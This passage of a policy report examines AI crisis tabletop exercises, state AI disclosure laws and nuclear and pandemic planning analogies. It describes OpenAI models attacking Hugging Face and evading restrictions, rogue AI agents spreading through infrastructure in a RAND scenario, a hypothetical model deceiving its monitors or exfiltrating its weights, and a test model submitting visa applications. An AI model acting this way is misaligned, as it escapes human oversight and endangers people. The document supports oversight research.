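CISA then drafted a playbook and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises. The final AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information.

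CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* includes the scenario of the first exercise and a list of objectives for both, but not the scenario of the second or an after-action report. The public can therefore judge whether the playbook CISA produced is sensible, but has little way to see what problems participants ran into or judge whether the playbook fixes them.

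The exercises also covered only cybersecurity incidents in which participants had to pass information between organisations. OpenAI took part in the first one. When its own models attacked Hugging Face two years later, the early warnings got lost between two teams inside OpenAI. An exercise on communication between organisations would not have revealed that weakness.

### RAND's rogue agents

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and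 begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

In all four sessions, the players' decisions depended on who they thought was responsible. They favoured largely incompatible responses, especially towards China.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in other theatres, such as the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
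| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | An essential partner |

A government that guessed wrong could spend the first week preparing to fight the country whose help it needed. Smith and colleagues therefore report strong demand for ways to attribute an AI attack quickly. This demand seems realistic, since in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI took four days to connect a publicly announced intrusion with its own models, even though it had the logs. The finding also supports the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September, since a message from Beijing might help American officials rule out one row of the table.

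The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures resemble what Mengesha and colleagues call no-regret capabilities, although the two groups used different methods.

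Players in every session wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could. Nobody had a list of the systems most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors instead. They pointed out that private companies own most of what they wanted to turn off, that many of the robots might be foreign-made, and that an off switch might have to be built into the hardware in case the software was already compromised. In two sessions, the players raised the security and civil rights problems that such switches would create. They also wanted estimates of the economic damage their emergency measures would do, which are needed for the comparison in Gruetzemacher's escalation rule.

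The bluntest conclusion was that the United States had not worked out a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, or built the means to carry one out. How much weight this conclusion deserves depends partly on who took part.

| Session | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
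| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last session. Analysts at a think tank may not know what plans exist. Officials are more likely to know, and some played posts they knew at first hand, but an official who knew of a classified plan could not have mentioned it in front of outsiders. An open exercise therefore cannot show whether a plan is missing or secret. RAND also invited many players because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so a real committee might take longer to understand what was happening.

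### Other scenarios, and a room without a manual

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins after the damage is done, while its Two Moonshots scenario is about a capability jump. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots based on six sessions. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks for official support.

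The players struggled most to judge whether the technical claims were true. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Players who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, and accepted that this would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China, and neither group could settle the disagreement with the evidence they had.

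Anthropic put real officials in a milder version of this position in November 2026, when it announced, based on a forecast, that it had met its research threshold. An official who had taken part in Two Moonshots would at least know to ask who in government could check that claim.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with the help of AI, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict the AI models or target the people most likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

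The reports on these three scenarios cover 20 sessions. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners. RAND chose which scenarios to write up first, so the published findings may not be typical of the other simulations.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a smaller exercise, held on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. It opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Players later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible discovery of AGI in China. They played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments, including China's. Having someone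 play China is an advantage over exercises in which everyone plays the same side, because that player can respond to the Americans' misjudgements.

One participant, Peter Huang, concluded afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. The institute's account is short and doesn't list the players or record their decisions, so it is weaker evidence than RAND's reports. Still, Huang reached almost the same conclusion as RAND's players, though different people ran his exercise.

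### What governments have rehearsed since 2025

Governments have mostly left public exercises on loss of control to think tanks. The Canadian government has come closest to holding its own. In the spring of 2025, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI national security scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business, and CIGI published a report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. A government that wants both frank outside advice and a public record can get them by working with an organization that routinely publishes its work.

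*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes scenarios that departments could use to build exercises, but publishing a scenario does not mean that anybody has rehearsed it.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise CSIS ran on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Members of two US House of Representatives committees played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. It was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

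Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five came from the growing use of AI in transport, such as the software that plans cargo movements. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The legislators spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, then attacked the commercial software that shippers depend on, and finally the data behind decisions about cargo. It aimed to delay American forces more than to cause permanent damage.

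The CSIS game showed how one program plays when its designers give it Chinese doctrine and past attacks. CSIS went too far in concluding that the game had shown how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, because nobody could compare the program's moves with those of Chinese commanders. The legislators' choices are better evidence, because legislators allocate defence money in real life. CSIS published the weak points anyway, along with advice to Congress on funding and information sharing. Legislators are also useful players because only they can grant the shutdown powers that RAND's players could not find.

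Finance ministries and central banks disclose much less. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), released on 31 July, reports that authorities from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on 18 May. According to the bank, the sessions tested improvements identified in earlier exercises, including one in 2024. That is good practice, since many organisations hold an exercise once and never check whether anything changed. But the bank described the improvements only in general terms, such as incident response and crisis communication, so the public cannot verify them.

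EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported in October that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, expected the G7 to hold tabletop drills on AI risks, though officials had not announced a date. In the official statement, ministers said only that they had discussed how advanced AI affects cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*.

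### The companies' private rehearsals

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They expected a cyberattack that would cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

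The rehearsals focus more on how people would react to a disaster than on the disaster itself. According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down but would struggle to do it. Congress understands the technology poorly, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable models. The executives are preparing mainly by rushing to educate members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

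OpenAI replied that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and does not regard those scenarios as inevitable. Its reply did not specify what the exercises cover, who attends or what the company has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such exercises private. They rehearse data breaches, product recalls and the sudden loss of a chief executive, and they seldom publish the results. Executives need to be able to discuss whether their product might kill people, and what they would do, without being quoted in a newspaper or in court. A frank forecast of how particular politicians would behave would insult people the company has to work with. Any rehearsal of an attack would involve details of the company's defences that could help attackers.

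Only that last reason protects anyone outside the company. The others protect the company's reputation, legal position and relations with Washington. These interests are legitimate, but they are weaker grounds for secrecy when the disaster would mainly harm other people.

Lawson objects that such exercises work as marketing, with a company using a frightening story to win Congress over to policies that suit it. Lawson accepts that planning for uncertain dangers is worthwhile and that some wargames are serious research. The objection also partly applies to RAND. It developed the "day after" method in the 1990s, and donors to the centre that ran Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Its report lists the donors, sets out the scenario and explains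 how the team picked the players, so a sceptical reader can look for bias. A member of Congress who hears the gist of a company's private exercise has nothing comparable to examine.

The more worrying possibility is that companies are rehearsing their political response and neglecting their emergency response. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in 2025, and its new 30-minute rule is an obvious thing to drill. The company could say whether it has rehearsed the rule without revealing anything about its detectors.

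### What secrecy cost in Exercise Cygnus

None of the disasters in the AI exercises has happened, so nobody can compare the exercises' findings with real events. Exercise Cygnus, the British government's rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, allows that comparison. According to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020), it lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from the Department of Health, 12 other departments, the health service, local services, several prisons and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

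Cygnus was larger and more realistic than a tabletop exercise, though a tabletop exercise had come first. In Cygnus Reports' *Submissions to the ICO regarding case ref. IC-91642-W3P0* (2021), lawyers for a campaigner describe it as a command post exercise, in which staff work from their usual posts and pass messages as they would in a crisis. *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (Pegg, 2020) explains that the scenario was a worst case in which flu affected up to half the population and caused up to 400,000 excess deaths.

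Public Health England, then responsible for disease control, wrote the report, which participants received in 2017. It concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". In *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals*, Peat (2020) highlighted a lack of joint plans at the tactical level and demand for services that exceeded local capacity.

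The public could not yet read the report when COVID-19 reached Britain. Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 20 April 2020, and he also went to the High Court. The *Guardian* published a leaked copy in early May. According to the Cygnus Reports website, which documents Qureshi's campaign, the health department rejected his request on 19 May. The department published the report on 20 October, and Qureshi dropped the court case, as Clare Dyer reported in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

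In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, a minister explains the delay by saying that the government does not routinely publish reports on exercises, and that publishing this one in the middle of a pandemic might have harmed the response. That fear might have been reasonable in April, but after the leak it is hard to see what the delay protected. In Leigh Day's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020), Qureshi and the journalist Tommy Greene complain that the official version was exactly the document the *Guardian* had published five months earlier.

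Publishing the report did not reveal everything. According to Cygnus Reports, Qureshi withdrew his case after the department said it did not have other documents he had requested, in particular a report on population triage, or how to choose whom to treat when there is not enough care for everyone. In December 2020, the *Telegraph* published a document showing that the department had received such a report from the health service three years earlier. Officials may have misled the campaigners or merely lost track of their own papers, but either way, readers of the published report had not seen one of the hardest questions a pandemic would raise.

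Earlier publication might not have changed how Britain prepared. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), ministers said they had already accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each of them. One result was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials quickly adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020. So the exercise led to useful work in private, and that work did not require publication.

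The same statement notes that officials had not designed Cygnus to consider other kinds of pandemic, or to find ways of preventing a virus from spreading widely. Publishing the report in 2017 would not have filled those gaps by itself. Pandemic flu was at the top of the public risk register throughout these years, so the danger was already known. A 57-page report about flu could not be expected, on its own, to give Britain mass testing and contact tracing in early 2020.

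But "acted on" can mean anything from finished to barely begun, and between 2017 and 2020 nobody outside the system could ask which it was. Doctors, care homes, local councils and opposition politicians did not know about the 22 recommendations, so they could not press for them. Epidemiologists could not object that the scenario assumed widespread infection. Earlier publication would probably have improved the routine parts of the response, such as local plans and spare capacity, and might have prompted somebody to ask about viruses other than flu.

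Exercise Alice came closest to the actual emergency but stayed hidden for longer than Cygnus. In Alice, also held in 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, so outside experts could have learned more about COVID-19 from it than from Cygnus. Qureshi went on to press for answers about Alice in *What are the Government hiding about their response to Covid-19?*, and outside experts were still asking about it in October 2021.

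### Candour behind closed doors

The best argument for keeping exercises private is that people admit ignorance only when it is safe. An exercise is useful when a player says she does not know who has the power to close a port, or that the plan everybody is citing has never worked. If she expects the remark to be published under her name, she may say something reassuring instead, and the organisers learn nothing. Publicity could also distort the design. The British government built Cygnus to test its systems "to the extreme", and ministers who expected front-page coverage of the results might have chosen a milder flu. Public Health England's assessment was harsh, perhaps because it was written for colleagues.

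RAND's reports show that an exercise can be held in private and its results still published. They describe the players by type and career and attribute no remark to a named person, but they record the players' judgement that the country lacked a plan. This method works less well when officials play themselves. If only one health minister takes part, a published sentence about what the health minister did not know identifies her. Publishing was also easier for RAND than for Public Health England, which was partly reporting on its own failings.

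Governments can reduce this problem by publishing each recommendation and what has happened to it, without the discussion that led to it. In 2017, Britain could have reported that local areas lacked joint plans, then reported a year later how many had since written one. This would have embarrassed the ministers responsible for the plans, but no individual player. The promise that players could speak candidly was never meant to protect ministers from that.

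## Laws that split disclosure between the public and the regulator

Public Health England could be frank about Exercise Cygnus because it was writing for colleagues, but this meant outsiders could not press for its recommendations. Lawmakers who regulate AI have tried to allow both frankness and outside pressure by making developers publish some information and send other information to a government office in confidence. California did this first, in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied much of its wording.

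The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. It addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The danger must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

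Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Legislature analysis (2025) describes its successor as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### What California makes public

The main public document is the safety framework. A large developer has to publish one that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment. The developer also has to follow its framework, and if it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

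This gives legal force to the kind of promise that Anthropic and OpenAI had made voluntarily, but each company still writes its own. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes an earlier draft that required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires only a description of the developer's approach. A vague framework is hard to breach, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework as much as it likes, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's own policy is slightly stricter, since the company must post a new version by the day it takes effect.

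Developers also have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a model as released once a third party can use it for purposes other than developing or testing it. A company can therefore use a model internally for years without publishing a report on it.

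Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to show the full text to anyone, so officials have no routine way to check whether a redaction is justified. Anthropic's voluntary rules go further, because its external reviewers see nearly everything and can comment publicly on the redactions.

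### What only the state receives

Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling OES in writing. The law requires no other regular information about unreleased models.

Developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

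- somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is killed or hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model kills or injures someone
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

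A capability jump is not on the law's list. The Hugging Face attack probably isn't either, although it is the best-known case of a company's models escaping its controls. It caused no reported injuries, and no reported damage on the scale the law covers. OpenAI's agents did get around their restrictions, but this happened during a hacking test, which the company could have argued was meant to provoke such behaviour.

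The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request. OES must limit access to reports on internal deployment to staff who need to see them. The attorney general or OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even these readers may get versions that omit whatever companies characterise as trade secrets. The law's stated reason for the secrecy is that publication could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason while the response is under way, but the exemption has no end date.

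OES gives legislators a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The first due date is 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Employees are the main independent check on what companies tell OES. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report each quarter to their directors and officers, except any the complaint accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

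These rules help with the problem in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, where worried staff didn't know whom in government to tell. But they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on the training team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to a journalist or an outside researcher.

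### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions are nearly the same as those in SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for the office and need its approval to submit internal summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. The act has no section on whistleblowers. It exempts incident reports and internal summaries from records requests, but the exemption for summaries cites the section on published frameworks instead of the one that requires the summaries, an error that a requester might try to exploit.

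Illinois added audits in its law, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the work to be done on its premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls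 work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Even when the emergency agency or the attorney general asks for access to the report, the company may black out passages on the usual grounds. The act does not give officials a right to unredacted audit reports, though its drafters must have expected officials to obtain some, because it exempts any in their possession from records requests. The only outsider with a right to see the redacted passages is therefore an auditor whom the company chose and pays.

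| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can change the quarterly schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
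| First combined report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, with a summary sent to the attorney general but not made public.

The European Union shares more with the regulator and less with the public. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks, which they may redact only if national security law requires it. They owe the public summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. Their deadlines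 for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

### The White House Accord

Congress has passed no equivalent of these laws. Instead, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project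 optimism and police yourselves." Federal legislation might follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

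The roadmap is the only item on this list that the companies have agreed to announce. The list does not include publishing the auditors' findings or the board committees' conclusions, and it sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline without telling the public anything more than that it had hired an auditor.

The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this first "action" to a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the accompanying warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Submitting visa applications would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, so this request may cover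 smaller incidents than the state laws do. The companies' main federal commitments remain part of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord".

### A jump on day 0

Suppose all three state laws are fully in force, as they should be from January 2028. On day 0, a large developer finds that a model it has not released can do research that its predecessors could not attempt. The model has crossed a threshold in the company's published framework. The company sent its last quarterly summaries the day before, and it keeps using the model internally.

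The table shows what regulators must have received by each date. In the second case, the model also deceives the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Staff realise this the same day.

| By day | The model only becomes more capable | The model also deceives its monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A warning to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
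| 3 | Nothing | Incident reports in New York and Illinois |
| 15 | Nothing | An incident report in California |
| 30 | Nothing | Nothing further |
| 90 | In all three states, a summary of any risk assessment the company has made of its internal use | The same summary |

The company would not have to tell the public anything in either case. The only public deadline that could fall within the 90 days applies to changes to its framework. If the company rewrote the framework on day 0, it would have to publish the new text by day 30.

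Only Illinois would require an auditor to look, and only once a year. The auditor would judge whether the company had followed its framework, not measure what the model could do. An auditor on site on day 15 might well notice the jump, but confidentiality rules could prevent them from mentioning it until the report came out. Auditors hired under the White House Accord have no deadline.

The EU code would add little. A company that intends to sell the model in Europe has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but the notice concerns the model's size. The full risk report is not due until release. Deception that harmed nobody would probably not count as a serious incident, though if the model had copied out its own weights, the company would have five days to report it.

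The 90 days are a worst case. If jumps happened at random times within the quarter, regulators would wait 45 days on average. But the summary only has to cover assessments the company has made, so a company still testing its new model might have nothing to summarise.

Whether such intervals are too long depends on how fast the jump continues. In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, AI research moves ten times faster than today. Three days would bring about as much progress as a month does now, 15 days about as much as five months, and 90 days about as much as two and a half years. The state's 72-hour rule for incidents would still be useful at that speed, but the quarterly rule would not, because the model might be obsolete by the time the summary describing it arrived. By comparison, OpenAI's internal rule allows staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false.

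Voluntary promises lead to faster disclosure in this example. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating within a day, and Anthropic has promised an analysis of any significantly riskier internal model within 30 days. Anthropic can rewrite that promise, but if the company kept it, the public could learn about the jump two months before Anthropic had to tell California's emergency office.

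A jump could also fall outside these laws because all three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. A model below the threshold could be more dangerous than last year's models above it. California's remedy is sensible but slow. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

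Each state requires large developers to publish the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but none requires them to tell anyone promptly when a model crosses one. The simplest fix would be to require developers to notify the regulator within 72 hours. This would close most of the gap, and a one-line notice would reveal few trade secrets. Early judgements about capability are often wrong, so a cautious company might report models that turn out to be ordinary. The states have already accepted that problem for incidents, since all three let developers amend their reports later.

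### Trade secrets and channels nobody can check

Companies object that these disclosures could leak their methods to rivals and help attackers. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, partly by adding protocols to protect proprietary information. They also delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests that leading developers will accept an outsider reading their confidential information if the outsider cannot take it away.

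The security argument is strong for some details. An account of how a model fooled its monitors could teach others to build a model that does the same, and later models might learn the method from their training data. The argument is much weaker for the fact that an incident happened, its date and its rough severity. SB 53 treats all of this information alike and keeps it from the public until OES combines it into a yearly total.

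Critics say that nobody can tell whether a confidential channel works. The public record would look much the same whether a regulator read every report closely or filed them unread. The federal government has gone further than the states by keeping even the rules confidential. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September by the advocacy group ARI and its co-signers, urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind that order and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. This objection is stronger than the usual one about redactions, because outsiders cannot judge whether an agency is following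 rules they have not read.

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules, so a researcher who suspects that a company has ignored its framework can do little except report it to that office. California's largest penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would hurt those companies more than the fine.

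Little official evidence exists yet on how well these laws work. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits cannot begin until 2028. The report that OES must send legislators in January may show how many incidents companies reported. It must be anonymised, so it won't show which company reported late. It also cannot count incidents that a company decided did not qualify.

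California could also stop receiving its own reports of these incidents. SB 53 allows OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a report to the state, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to tell California anything. If OES did this, its yearly report could show fewer incidents only because companies were reporting them to the federal government instead. New York closed this gap by requiring developers to send its office a copy of whatever they send to the federal government.

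## Emergency plans for nuclear plants and failing banks

Long before California passed SB 53, regulators in older fields had to decide which parts of an emergency plan to publish. American nuclear plants publish how they will warn their neighbours but keep their defences against attackers secret. Large banks write plans for their own failure in two sections, one public and one confidential to regulators. European officials went further in 2012, when they hid even the existence of their plans for Greece to leave the euro.

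### What a reactor's neighbours know

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tightened its requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its *Emergency Planning* rule (1980) made operators submit their emergency plans. Under the current version, in the online federal code (eCFR's *Emergency plans*), no new reactor gets a full operating licence unless the NRC finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. The NRC assesses the operator's plan for the site and draws on a review by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, for the state and local plans covering the surrounding area.

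The plans must meet 16 standards. They must state who is responsible for what, describe how the operator will alert officials, and estimate how long an evacuation would take. Residents must regularly receive information on how they would hear about an emergency and what to do first, such as staying indoors and listening to a local radio station.

The rule sets up two zones around a large plant. Within about 10 miles, people could breathe in radioactive material or receive radiation from a passing plume, so planners consider evacuation, sheltering and potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid. Within about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food and water. According to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, officials may test supplies in the larger zone and remove unsafe food, and state officials can extend protective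 measures beyond either zone.

Whether an emergency plan is published depends on who has to act on it. Nuclear evacuation plans are public because thousands of people who don't work for the plant have to follow them.

The NRC also publishes a scale of four emergency levels. The table illustrates the levels with an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, in which a plant loses the electricity it needs to cool its reactor.

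| Level | Meaning | A plant losing power |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, but no release needs a response outside the plant | The grid connection fails |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or could do so | One source of power is left |
| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | The last source fails |
| General Emergency | A dangerous release could reach people beyond the site | The blackout goes on |

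The most serious condition sets the emergency level. If four conditions point to an Unusual Event and one to a Site Area Emergency, the operator declares a Site Area Emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC adjusted the definitions in this public scale to cover attacks on plants.

Louisiana's emergency office, GOHSEP, explains in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* that residents don't need to do anything during an Unusual Event or an Alert. Officials can announce a minor problem without starting an evacuation because people can look up what these terms mean.

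### Guards and exercise scenarios

Federal law keeps a nuclear plant's physical security plan confidential as Safeguards Information, a category for details that would help someone attack or sabotage a nuclear site. An attacker could use the number of guards on a night shift, for example, but a family doesn't need it to decide whether to leave home. These details have to stay secret for as long as the defences they describe are in use.

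Exercise scenarios are kept secret for a much shorter time. Each plant holds a large exercise with state and local responders about every two years. The operator sends the scenario to the NRC beforehand, but the participants are not supposed to see it, since they could then prepare for that particular failure. The scenario no longer needs protecting after the exercise. The NRC assesses the plant's staff, and FEMA assesses the state and local responders and publishes a report. The rule requires the plant and the responders to correct the deficiencies that an exercise reveals.

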